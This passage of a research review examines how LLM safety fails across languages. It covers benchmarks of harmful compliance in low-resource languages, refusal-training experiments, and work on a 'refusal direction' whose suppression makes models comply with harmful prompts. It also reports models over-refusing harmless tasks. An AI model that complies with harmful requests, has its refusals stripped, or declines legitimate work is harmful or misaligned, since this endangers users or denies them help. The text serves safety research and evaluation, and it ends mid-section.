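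Zhang and colleagues included Gemini 2.5 Flash when they ran MultiJail, the translated test from 2023. In their results, no version of Gemini gave harmful replies to more than 11.8% of the prompts across ten languages. The two results could both be right, because the languages and prompts differ, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that the model complies with half or more of harmful requests in Hausa or Igala.

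Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, avoided labelling replies as safe or unsafe, because they considered LLM judges unreliable in the languages they studied: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They wrote a list of stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and the Swahili "Samahani", and calculated how likely a model was to produce one of them. For a prompt $x$ and stock phrases $y_1, \dots, y_n$, their measure comes to

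$$P_{\text{refusal}}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i \mid x)$$

The share of responses that began a refusal averaged about 1%, which the paper describes as a failure to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. The average depends heavily on Hausa, where the share was 3.6% for translated prompts. It was below 0.25% in each of the other three languages.

That description is too strong. The table of results has no English figure for comparison, and a model that refuses every time in its own words would also score close to zero. Swahili has one of the lowest scores, yet Llama's published reply to a Swahili request for help with a fake bank account begins with words meaning "I am not able to", and a native speaker noted that the model showed concern for safety. Some of the prompts also don't call for a refusal, such as one asking whether a business can sue a competitor for defamation.

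The native speakers' notes on the replies are more informative and resemble the Somali results. Qwen answered Twi prompts in French after mistaking the language for Wolof, and a model adapted to African languages produced an unprompted Bible verse. Much of the Amharic output consisted of corrupted or invented words. Oppong and colleagues argue that the models nevertheless understand many harmful requests but fail to connect them to refusal. Their chief example is a Swahili reply from Mistral, a French model, that offers to find a buyer for stolen goods. They call the reply coherent and say the model clearly understood the request, but the note printed with the example describes only a "limited understanding" of the Swahili. Their main evidence is measurements of the models' internal activations.

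### Whether local wording matters

Native speakers can also phrase requests as people in their community would. Faruna's test can't isolate the effect of this phrasing, because its English requests are blunt while the others come with a story, such as a royal court, a historical drama or a collection of folklore. A model might comply because of the language or the story. Faruna says Gemini also refused most English requests framed this way, but gives no figures. One person wrote the requests in all four languages, and Faruna recommends a review by native speakers.

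Oppong and colleagues made the cleaner comparison, between literal and natural-sounding versions of the same prompts. They machine-translated prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English test set, and native speakers among the authors corrected the translations to produce the literal version. The same speakers then rewrote each prompt to sound natural in their community and checked one another's work. The authors describe the resulting set, LoDNA, as limited in scale.

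Localizing the prompts made almost no difference. The probability of a stock refusal rose slightly, from 1.05% for the literal prompts to 1.15% for the localized ones, though one would expect it to fall if local wording slipped past safety training. Mistral's did fall slightly, from 1.00% to 0.87%. Probabilities this close to zero had little room to drop further. The rewriting was also often light. The two Swahili versions of the fake bank account request differ only in the word for "fake", so this tested natural phrasing more than dangers that outsiders would miss.

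Chinese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of text is less likely to explain safety failures in Taiwanese Mandarin. That makes it a better place to look for other causes. For *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), Hsu, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts about scams, illegal financial advice, medical misinformation, gender discrimination, hatred of social groups and political manipulation. Many of the harmless prompts closely resemble harmful ones. For example, a fake notice from a shopping site asks the buyer to follow a link and confirm payment details, while its harmless counterpart only confirms an order.

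They used the prompts to test classifiers, which developers place around a chat model to catch dangerous text. This is a test of a system-level safeguard, so it doesn't show whether any chat model would refuse. They scored each classifier by

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts it caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of harmful prompts it missed. A perfect score is 1.

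| Category | Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | Breeze Guard (MediaTek) |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Illegal financial advice | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Medical misinformation | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Gender discrimination | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Hatred of social groups | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Political manipulation | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Overall | 0.69 | 0.86 |

A classifier that never raised a false alarm would score 0.18 if it caught about one scam in ten. Hsu and colleagues blame a lack of local knowledge, since the scams imitate Taiwanese shopping sites and use phrases that local fraudsters favour. They support this with two examples in which IBM's general chat model missed a Taiwanese insult that MediaTek's model recognized.

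The scores only partly fit that explanation. The political prompts include local slurs, yet Granite Guardian caught every one of them without a false alarm. It also did well on hatred of social groups, the kind of content in both examples. It failed on scams and investment offers, which read like polite business messages. It may be poor at recognizing fraud in any language, but the benchmark has no equivalent English scams to test this.

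MediaTek also wrote the test and built Breeze Guard, the classifier with the higher overall score, which it trained on the same six categories. On two English tests, Breeze Guard did worse than IBM's Granite Guardian, scoring 0.49 against 0.65 on one and 0.83 against 0.87 on the other in its better mode. So a company can train a classifier to catch Taiwanese scams, but it is less clear that Granite Guardian missed them because it lacked information about Taiwan. Neuwinger and colleagues have more direct evidence that localization matters, since their adapted prompts exposed failures that translated versions did not.

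People also mix languages in one message or type their language in Latin letters. A test in one standard written form is weak evidence of how a model handles such messages.

### Separating the prompt from the language

The statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to MultiJail separates a language model's general weakness in a language from weakness on only a few odd prompts, which an average unsafe rate can't do. One term, $\gamma$, represents the difficulty that all prompts in a language share, and another, $\tau$, represents the extra difficulty of a single prompt in that language.

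Suppose a model has a general safety of $\theta=2$ and faces ten equally weighted prompts whose difficulty in English is $\beta=0$. Assume also that it has no particular strength or weakness in any language, so $\delta=0$. In English it replies safely $\sigma(2)=88\%$ of the time. In language A every prompt is somewhat harder, with $\gamma=0.8$, and the rate falls to $\sigma(1.2)=77\%$. Language B adds no general difficulty ($\gamma=0$), but two of its prompts have an extra difficulty of $\tau=2.8$. The model replies safely to those two 31% of the time and to the other eight 88% of the time, so the average is also 77%. Language A may need more safety training, but for language B researchers should first check the translations of the two harder prompts.

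To fit this to real data, the researchers scored the replies with GPT-5.2 and set $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ to zero for English, which serves as the baseline. Even so, if all the Swahili prompts look harder by the same amount, a large $\gamma$ would fit the data as well as a large $\tau$ on every prompt.

They resolved it with anchors, the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages. They held $\tau$ close to zero for these, so they attributed any shift in the anchors' results to the difficulty of the language. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pulls $\tau$ towards zero unless the data clearly require a large value. Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of anchors on simulated data with known answers. It worked well when some distorted prompts were harder and others easier. When half of the prompts were distorted, all in the same direction, 60% of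 the chosen anchors were bad, which is worse than choosing at random.

In Javanese, 44% of the remaining prompts had an extra difficulty larger than the language's general shift, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages, including Chinese and Bengali. Language and kind of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in $\tau$, and the rest was specific to individual prompts.

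Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest values of $\tau$ cluster in physical harms, above all theft, and suggest that models transfer such concepts to other languages less well than abstract ones such as discrimination. The theft result depends almost entirely on one prompt, the request about hot-wiring a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest values, each in a different language. Theft averages 4.0 among the 100 largest values, but without those seven it would average about 2.1, slightly below discrimination.

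Translation quality explained very little of $\tau$ overall, but most of the bad translations found made requests milder. In Bengali, a question about selling illegal drugs became one about medicine, and 70% of the models' replies to it were counted as safe. Some of the replies counted as unsafe may have been reasonable answers to the milder question, in which case errors like this make a model look less safe in Bengali than it is.

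Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali checked 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large values of $\tau$ for cultural mismatch, and found it in 12. Some of these referred to things that mean little outside the United States, such as the FBI or a social security number, and in five the request sounded less threatening, less specific or different in tone. A model might miss the danger for the same reason. But nobody examined a comparison group of ordinary prompts, and a set written by Americans presumably contains many references to the FBI that cause no trouble. Zhang and colleagues claim only that cultural mismatch is a plausible factor.

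A prediction test gave their most useful evidence on how much language matters. They held out a fifth of the data and tried to predict which replies in it would be safe. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe reply above a random unsafe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| What the prediction uses | Score |
|---|---|
| Language only | 0.53 |
| Model only | 0.70 |
| Model and language | 0.71 |
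| Prompt and language | 0.89 |
| Full statistical model | 0.94 |

For these models and these ten languages, language made almost no difference once the model was taken into account. The choice of model and the wording of the request mattered far more. The result would probably be different in a language that the models can barely write, such as Somali.

The method can't separate every cause. If all the companies neglected Swahili in their safety training, the resulting weakness would appear in $\gamma$ as a difficulty of the language, because $\delta$ captures only differences between models.

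### Which models, and what about Chinese?

None of these five studies tested a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The 16 models behind the 61 configurations were mostly cheaper and faster versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their average unsafe rates over ten languages ranged from 2.3% to 4.4% for Claude and from 5.3% to 28.1% for Grok, so results from one company's model don't reliably predict another's. All these companies have released newer models since.

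The Somali and LoDNA tests used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The results matter to people who run such a model on their own computer or use a cheap service built on one. But they are weak evidence about the largest models, and could overstate or understate the risk there. A larger model would probably write better Somali and produce less nonsense, but its safety training would determine whether refusals or harmful answers took the place of that nonsense.

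These studies provide little recent evidence on Chinese. The Taiwanese benchmark tested classifiers and made no matched comparison with English. Zhang and colleagues included Chinese, but their labels are less certain in Chinese than in English. On 30 Chinese replies, GPT-5.2's agreement with two human evaluators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.56 and 0.90, compared with 0.92 and 1.00 in English. The small difference between English and Chinese in OpenAI's models in 2023 would be hard to detect with labels that uncertain.

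## Training experiments: how far English safety data carries over

Researchers who train a model themselves, instead of testing a finished one, can vary its safety data and see how its refusals change. Their experiments suggest that English safety data carries over well to languages the model has already learned, but poorly to languages it has barely learned, where even safety data in the language itself may do little.

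### Safety data in languages the model barely knows

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) started with the pretrained 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. They took safety examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between pairs of replies, and machine-translated them so that each language had the same data. Five of their ten languages were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). They trained one version of the model to imitate the good replies in all ten languages. They then trained a second version with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on the translated preferences. For comparison, they tested Meta's chat version of Llama 2.

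They tested each version on translated AdvBench requests. GPT-4 labelled English translations of the replies as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. Their harmful rate is the share of replies labelled harmful, after excluding the irrelevant ones.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful, high-resource (%) | Harmful, low-resource (%) | Relevant, high-resource (%) | Relevant, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
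| Pretrained only | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuned in ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

Before safety training, the harmful rate differed by only 3 points between high-resource and low-resource languages. Fine-tuning on equal amounts of data lowered the rate by 20.0 points in the high-resource languages and 9.8 in the low-resource ones, which widened the gap to 13 points. (Shen and colleagues print the first drop as 23.0, apparently because they subtracted from the low-resource starting rate.) When they fine-tuned on one language at a time, data in a high-resource language helped only the high-resource languages, and data in a low-resource language helped neither group.

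This model was trained on as much safety data in Hausa as in English, so a shortage of that data can't fully explain its weak refusals in Hausa. Shen and colleagues trace the limit to pretraining, which included too little Hausa for the model to learn much from the safety examples. Their best evidence is that the reward model picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where chance is 50%. Reinforcement learning in Hausa or Kamba was therefore rewarding replies more or less at random.

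They also tested the pretraining explanation directly by repeating the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups did not shrink.

Poor translation could produce the same pattern. Shen and colleagues used a fairly small translation model, and if its Kamba translations were bad, training on them would have had little effect, however much Kamba was in the language model's pretraining data. The researchers mention translation errors only as a problem for scoring the replies.

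The harmful rates are also calculated from a minority of the replies. Multiplying the averages in the table gives a rough unsafe rate for all replies. In the low-resource languages, this rate barely changes, from about 20% before training to between 18% and 21% afterwards. In the high-resource languages, it is higher for Meta's chat version than for the pretrained model, about 32% compared with 26%, because the chat version gave many more relevant replies. That 32% is hard to reconcile with the MultiJail results of Deng and colleagues, where the same chat model rarely gave harmful replies in English or Chinese. The comparison between languages is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

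### English refusals in 12 European languages

An experiment with a newer model and better-resourced languages gave much more encouraging results. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built RefusEU, a dataset that pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful reply. It covers six languages they class as high-resource (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

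Language models wrote the prompts and replies in each language, and safety classifiers filtered them. This left 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test prompts per language, with 100 of the test prompts for each of 14 kinds of harm. A researcher read 100 examples per language using machine translation. All the refusals were genuine and safe. The supposedly harmful replies were less reliable. In Polish, 96 of the 100 were dangerous, but in German only 57 were.

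Krasnodębska and colleagues tested what the new data would teach a model that did not already refuse harmful prompts. They started from two modified, public versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Other people had removed the refusal direction from both, which is the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. These versions gave harmful replies to 59% and 68% of the test prompts.

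The training method was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which makes the preferred reply more likely and the other reply less likely without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula for preferences as the reward model described earlier, but replaces the score $r$ with

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives to reply $y$, $\pi_0$ is the probability that it gave before training, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point.

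The table gives average unsafe rates on the RefusEU test, in percent.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
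| Meta's original model | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Training on English refusals alone lowered the average unsafe rate across all 12 languages to 2.5% in the smaller model and 5.1% in the larger one. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data is not enough to ensure safety in other languages. In the larger model, it wasn't enough for Slovenian or Slovak, where the unsafe rates were still 19.8% and 13.5%. But the Slovenian rate had started at 73.3%, so English data eliminated most of the unsafe responses even there.

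Training on all 12 languages worked best for the larger model, cutting the Slovenian rate to 1.5%. It used 12 times as much data as training on English alone, but the amount of data probably isn't the main reason for the improvement. Training on the six high-resource languages used half as much data as training on all 12 and still left the Slovenian rate at 11.1%. For the smaller model, the paper's table shows that the 12-language data was the worst of the four options, although the paper describes it as best for both models. Without repeat runs to show how much results vary by chance, differences of a point or two mean little.

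In the most informative comparison, the smaller model was trained on refusals in one language at a time, with the same number of examples for each. English was the best single choice. In seven of the other 11 languages, English refusals worked better than refusals in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the unsafe rate was 6.2% after training on English and 8.1% after training on Latvian. Transfer in the opposite direction was poor, and the model trained on Latvian still gave harmful replies to 35% of the English prompts. Refusals in a closely related language also helped, but less than English refusals. The unsafe rate in Czech was 5.6% after training on Polish and 2.4% after training on English.

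This result differs from what Shen and colleagues found, partly because "low-resource" covers very different languages. Training Llama 3.1 on Latvian lowered its unsafe rate in that language from 53.9% to 8.1%, while training Llama 2 on Hausa or Kamba had almost no effect. Llama 3.1 was evidently already good enough at Latvian to learn from the examples. An experiment on Latvian can't show that English refusals would carry over to Kamba.

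The RefusEU results may also be too optimistic. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, with the same kinds of harm and styles of request. This may be why the smaller model, after brief training on English refusals, beat Meta's original version by 15 points in the low-resource languages. The models may also have been relearning behavior from their earlier training. Removing the refusal direction doesn't erase all the effects of Meta's safety training, in English or in other languages, and Llama 3.1 70B had itself generated the refusals in the dataset. A model that had never learned to refuse might need more than 2,889 English examples.

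### Safer replies in the wrong language

Krasnodębska and colleagues also checked whether the models replied in the language of the prompt. The larger model almost always did. After training on English refusals, the smaller model replied in German to only 45% of German prompts, down from 88%, and in Slovak to only 23% of Slovak prompts, down from 74%.

This may help explain why English data made the smaller model safer than the larger one in Slovenian and Slovak. A model that answers a Slovak prompt in English can use its English refusals instead of having to refuse in Slovak. English data doesn't fully explain the switching, though. After training on all 12 languages, the smaller model replied in French to only 22% of the French prompts, even though the training data included thousands of French refusals.

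Refusing in English when the user wrote in another language blocks a request for help with a crime as well as any other refusal, but it is much less useful to a distressed person who can't read English.

The researchers used Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, to check whether safety training had damaged the models in other ways. It covered nine of the 12 languages, and they added Chinese and Korean. Average scores barely changed. The smaller model went from 52.4% before the training to between 52.0% and 52.4% after it, and the larger one went from 73.0% to between 72.7% and 72.9%. On this basis, they report that multilingual training can improve safety without reducing general performance.

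Their other test doesn't support that. They gave the models 50 ordinary writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and a language model rated how well each reply did the task from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the larger model's score fell from 4.15 to 3.31 after training on all 12 languages. The smaller model's score fell from 2.05 to 1.71 after the same training, and to 1.14 after English-only training. Correct answers to quiz questions are evidently weak evidence that a model can still write a usable reply in Lithuanian.

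The RefusEU experiments did not measure over-refusal, which is a serious omission because every prompt in the dataset is harmful and every preferred reply is a refusal. Nothing in the training taught the models when to help, so some of the drop in the writing scores could come from models declining harmless tasks.

### Does detoxification transfer better than refusal?

Other researchers had already found strong transfer from English, but for a different kind of safety. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tried to stop pretrained models from continuing a piece of text with insults, threats or obscenities. They trained the models with DPO on 24,576 English examples, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then tested the models with openings designed to provoke toxic text in 17 languages, including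 Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian.

Each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored them. An opening counted as a failure if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the failure rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Larger models improved less. The rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23. Li and colleagues think this is because they adjusted less than 2% of the larger models' parameters, to save computation.

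The training made the continuations less fluent and, in most of the models, less varied. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, but the team ran those tests on only one model and four languages.

Li and colleagues contrast their result with refusal, which they say transfers poorly, citing the 2023 tests and Shen and colleagues. One explanation is that the tasks differ. Detoxification mostly means avoiding certain words and ideas, and their measurements inside mGPT suggest that the model handles these in much the same way in many languages. To refuse, a model has to recognize what the user wants, which may be harmful even if every word is innocent, and then give a completely different kind of reply. Detoxification is also easier because a continuation that is off-topic or makes little sense still passes, as long as it isn't toxic.

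But the contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the studies asked different questions. Li and colleagues compared each language with itself before and after training. The 2023 tests compared other languages with English in models that already had safety training. GPT-4's unsafe rate on AdvBench, for example, was slightly higher in Chinese than in English, which counts as a gap, but it was below 3% in both. If GPT-4 without safety training would have complied with most of those prompts, as pretrained Llama 2 did when it gave a relevant reply, the low Chinese rate would also show that most of the safety training reached Chinese. (OpenAI may have used some Chinese safety data, so this isn't proof of transfer from English.)

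Li and colleagues also tested no low-resource languages, where refusal fails most badly, because Perspective API doesn't support them. Among the 17 languages they did test, the benefit was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and they expect weaker transfer to languages with less pretraining text.

They could partly predict how much toxicity would fall in each language from how often mGPT's internal representation of an English sentence matched that of its translation. They measured this using 200 toxic openings in English and each other language. Toxicity fell more in languages with more matches, and the correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation among languages. This pattern also fits the refusal experiments, in which English data worked well in Spanish and Portuguese and less well in Latvian.

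RefusEU comes closest to a direct comparison of refusal and detoxification. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested their smaller model on the toxic openings that Li and colleagues had used. Training on English refusals reduced the average share of harmful continuations across the 12 languages from 18.1% to 1.0%, the lowest result among the four training sets. Both refusal and detoxification carried over from English, at least in these European languages. How well the model knows a language probably affects the carryover more than whether it is learning refusal or detoxification.

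### What the remedies cost

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested Self-Defence, a method in which a model writes its own safety training data. A developer writes a few English examples, and the model generates more, translates them into other languages and is then trained on the result. In their test, they created 50 English examples, of which 30% were harmful requests with safe replies and the rest were ordinary questions. Translating these into nine languages gave 500 examples in all. After ChatGPT was trained on them, its average unsafe rate outside English on MultiJail fell from 10.2% to 4.0%.

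That is a large effect for about 15 harmful requests per language, although the training covered the same nine languages as the test. When the prompts included a known jailbreak text, the unsafe rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%, but the safety examples may not have caused the drop. In a smaller follow-up test on these jailbreak prompts, ChatGPT gave safe replies 37% of the time after training on no harmful requests, and 34% of the time after training on the 30% mixture.

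In the follow-up, Deng and colleagues also measured how much usefulness the model lost through safety training. They varied the share of harmful requests in the training data and tested usefulness on two sets of multilingual reasoning questions. The safety column averages the results with and without the jailbreak text.

| Harmful requests in training data | Safe replies (%) | Correct answers, average (%) | XNLI (%) | X-CSQA (%) |
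|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.7 | 46.7 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| 30% | 63.5 | 41.4 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| 70% | 82.2 | 40.8 | 31.7 | 50.0 |
| 100% | 90.7 | 35.3 | 23.3 | 47.2 |

Safety rose by 31 points and usefulness fell by 11. The steps in between are less certain, since each set had only 180 questions and the X-CSQA scores go down, up and down again. Most of the overall loss in usefulness is on XNLI, where the model has to choose one of three answers about whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model that scored 23% probably often gave none of the three. It may have declined to answer, but Deng and colleagues don't report how often it did.

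The researchers suspect that the safe replies in the training data were too simple, since most just declined and briefly explained why. They suggest training on fuller replies that explain the danger and try to talk the user out of it. The 30% mixture is more realistic than the 100% one because it keeps ordinary questions in the training data. It raised the share of safe replies to prompts without the jailbreak text from 82% to 93%, but lowered usefulness by about 5 points.

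Wang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without any training. They instructed ChatGPT to "think in English and then generate the response in the original language". In a test on three of XSafety's 14 categories (insults, crime and ethics), this lowered the average unsafe rate in four languages from 16.8% to 9.7%, or by 42%. The effect varied a great deal:

| Language | Unsafe without the instruction (%) | Unsafe with it (%) |
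|---|---|---|
| Russian | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 15.2 | 7.7 |
| French | 15.4 | 8.1 |
| Japanese | 23.7 | 20.3 |

The instruction changed nothing inside the model, so ChatGPT must already have been able to refuse many of these requests in Russian and Chinese. This fits the idea that prompts in other languages often failed to trigger its English safety training. The evidence would be stronger if Wang and colleagues had tested a control instruction, such as one to be careful, to see whether it worked as well. They also didn't measure over-refusal, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't solve the problem.

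A developer can also translate requests into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answers back. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this on ordinary writing tasks. It improved the smaller model's replies in the low-resource languages, including those from Meta's original version, but helped the larger model little. They measured only writing quality, so the effect on refusals is unknown. Translation could also remove the local wording that makes a request recognizably dangerous, as happened with some MultiJail prompts.

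Going through English is even less likely to help with harms that English safety data doesn't contain. Aakanksha and colleagues, researchers associated with the AI company Cohere, addressed this in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024). They had people write and label harmful prompts in eight languages and distinguished global harms, which are recognizable anywhere, from local ones, which depend on a particular culture. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO using different proportions of safety data. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) studies safety training for low-resource varieties of English, using Singlish, the English-based speech of Singapore, as its case. Such a variety can share much of its vocabulary with standard English and still have its own slang and insults.

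Some newer methods use the model's behaviour in its strongest language as a target for the others. MPO, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how strongly a model favours safe replies over unsafe ones in its dominant language, usually English, and trains it to show the same preference in other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares MPO with several other methods, using training examples written by GPT-4o. The preferred replies had to be helpful as well as safe, which is closer to what Deng and colleagues recommended than RefusEU's plain refusals are. But a target taken from English will reproduce whatever English safety training gets wrong, including any tendency to refuse too much.

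OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which often declined harmless prompts in the test by Neuwinger and colleagues, was the safest of the finished models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, with an unsafe rate of at most 1.9% in every language. It usually did this by declining to help, using the same English sentence. It replied in German to only about 1% of German prompts and in Polish to 15% of Polish prompts.

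## Measurements of refusal inside the model

The training experiments don't establish why an English refusal carries over to some languages and not others. When a model complies with a harmful request in Tajik, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. The reply looks the same in both cases, but researchers who have the model's weights can examine the numbers it computes while reading the prompt.

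### Activations, layers and the refusal direction

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of several thousand numbers called an activation. A series of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, then adjusts the activations using the rest of the text. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for patterns in where the activations from different prompts lie.

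To find a refusal direction, they run a set of harmful prompts $H$ and a set of harmless prompts $S$ through the model. They record the activation $x_l(t)$ at layer $l$, near the end of each prompt $t$, and subtract one average from the other:

$$r_l=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x_l(t)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}x_l(t)$$

The refusal direction points from a model's average internal activation on harmless prompts to its average on harmful ones. The calculation doesn't use data on whether the model refused. The direction got its name because Arditi and colleagues found in 2024, using English prompts, that suppressing it made chat models stop refusing and strengthening it made them refuse more.

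An invented model with only two numbers per activation shows how two languages can share a direction and still differ in safety.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Average harmful prompt | (5, 4) | (3.2, 2.6) |
| Refusal direction | (4, 3) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Length of the arrow | 5 | 2 |

The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how well they line up. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

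$$\cos=\frac{4\times1.2+3\times1.6}{5\times2}=0.96$$

so the directions are almost the same. But the second arrow is much shorter, which matters when the model has to judge a single prompt. A prompt's projection is how far it lies along the English direction. For a harmful prompt at (2.5, 2) in the other language, that is

$$\frac{4\times2.5+3\times2}{5}=3.2$$

The average projections in English are 1.4 for harmless prompts and 6.4 for harmful ones. Suppose the model refuses anything above the midpoint, 3.9, and individual prompts fall up to 2 on either side of their average. The model makes no mistakes in English. In the other language the averages are 2.2 and 4.1, so the two groups overlap. The model answers the harmful prompt at 3.2 and, if the harmful prompts are evenly spread, nearly half of them. It also refuses a few harmless ones. Several researchers have proposed roughly this explanation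 for failures outside English, though real models have no such sharp cut-off.

### One direction for many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built XSafety, made the strongest case that languages share a refusal direction, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate English prompts into 13 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba, with 572 harmful test prompts in each. They then used a classifier to label each reply as refusing or complying, based on its English translation.

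They then tested whether these directions cause refusal or merely accompany it, in which case suppressing them would make little difference. When they suppressed the direction calculated from English prompts, models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families complied with far more harmful prompts in every language. In the three models they examined most closely, suppressing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had about the same effect, with compliance near or above 90% in nearly all languages. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, compliance fell to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

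*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested transfer between English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The results suggest that the two languages share the features relevant to refusal in this model too.

If the direction is shared, something else has to explain why refusals fail. Wang and colleagues blame poor separation, as in the invented example. They measured it with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to prompts of its own kind, harmful or harmless, and $b$ its average distance to prompts of the other kind. The score is

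$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Averaged over all prompts, the separation score is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table gives each model's separation score and the percentage of harmful prompts it complied with before any intervention.

| | Llama 3.1 8B complied | Llama score | Qwen2.5-7B complied | Qwen score | Gemma 2 9B complied | Gemma score |
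|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

Gemma's results fit the explanation perfectly, with compliance rising as separation falls. The results for Llama and Qwen don't fit, because Yoruba has the second-best separation of the five languages in both models but by far the lowest refusal rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts are tightly grouped, which raises the separation score even though they lie close to the harmless prompts. If so, the score is a poor measure of how far apart the two groups are.

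The team's better evidence comes from individual prompts. The activations of harmful prompts that the model failed to refuse lay between those of refused prompts and those of harmless ones. When the team shifted the activations of these prompts towards those of the refused ones, the model refused nearly all of them.

The Yoruba compliance figures probably overstate the danger, because the classifier checked only whether the model refused, so nonsense like the Somali replies in Dahir's test could count as compliance. Nonsense is less likely to explain the Chinese figures, since these models write Chinese well. Llama complied with about 68 of the 572 prompts in Chinese and 11 in English.

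The team's choice of prompts also limits what "universal" means here. Before calculating the directions, they dropped every harmful prompt for which the model had a less than 50% chance of starting its reply with a typical refusal word. This makes sense for studying refusal, but it means that any direction for Yoruba comes from the minority of Yoruba prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. The finding is therefore that when a model refuses, it does so in much the same way in many languages.

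### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the method on a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B, with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model complied with 5% of the harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

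The table shows the compliance rate, in percent, after suppressing the direction from each language.

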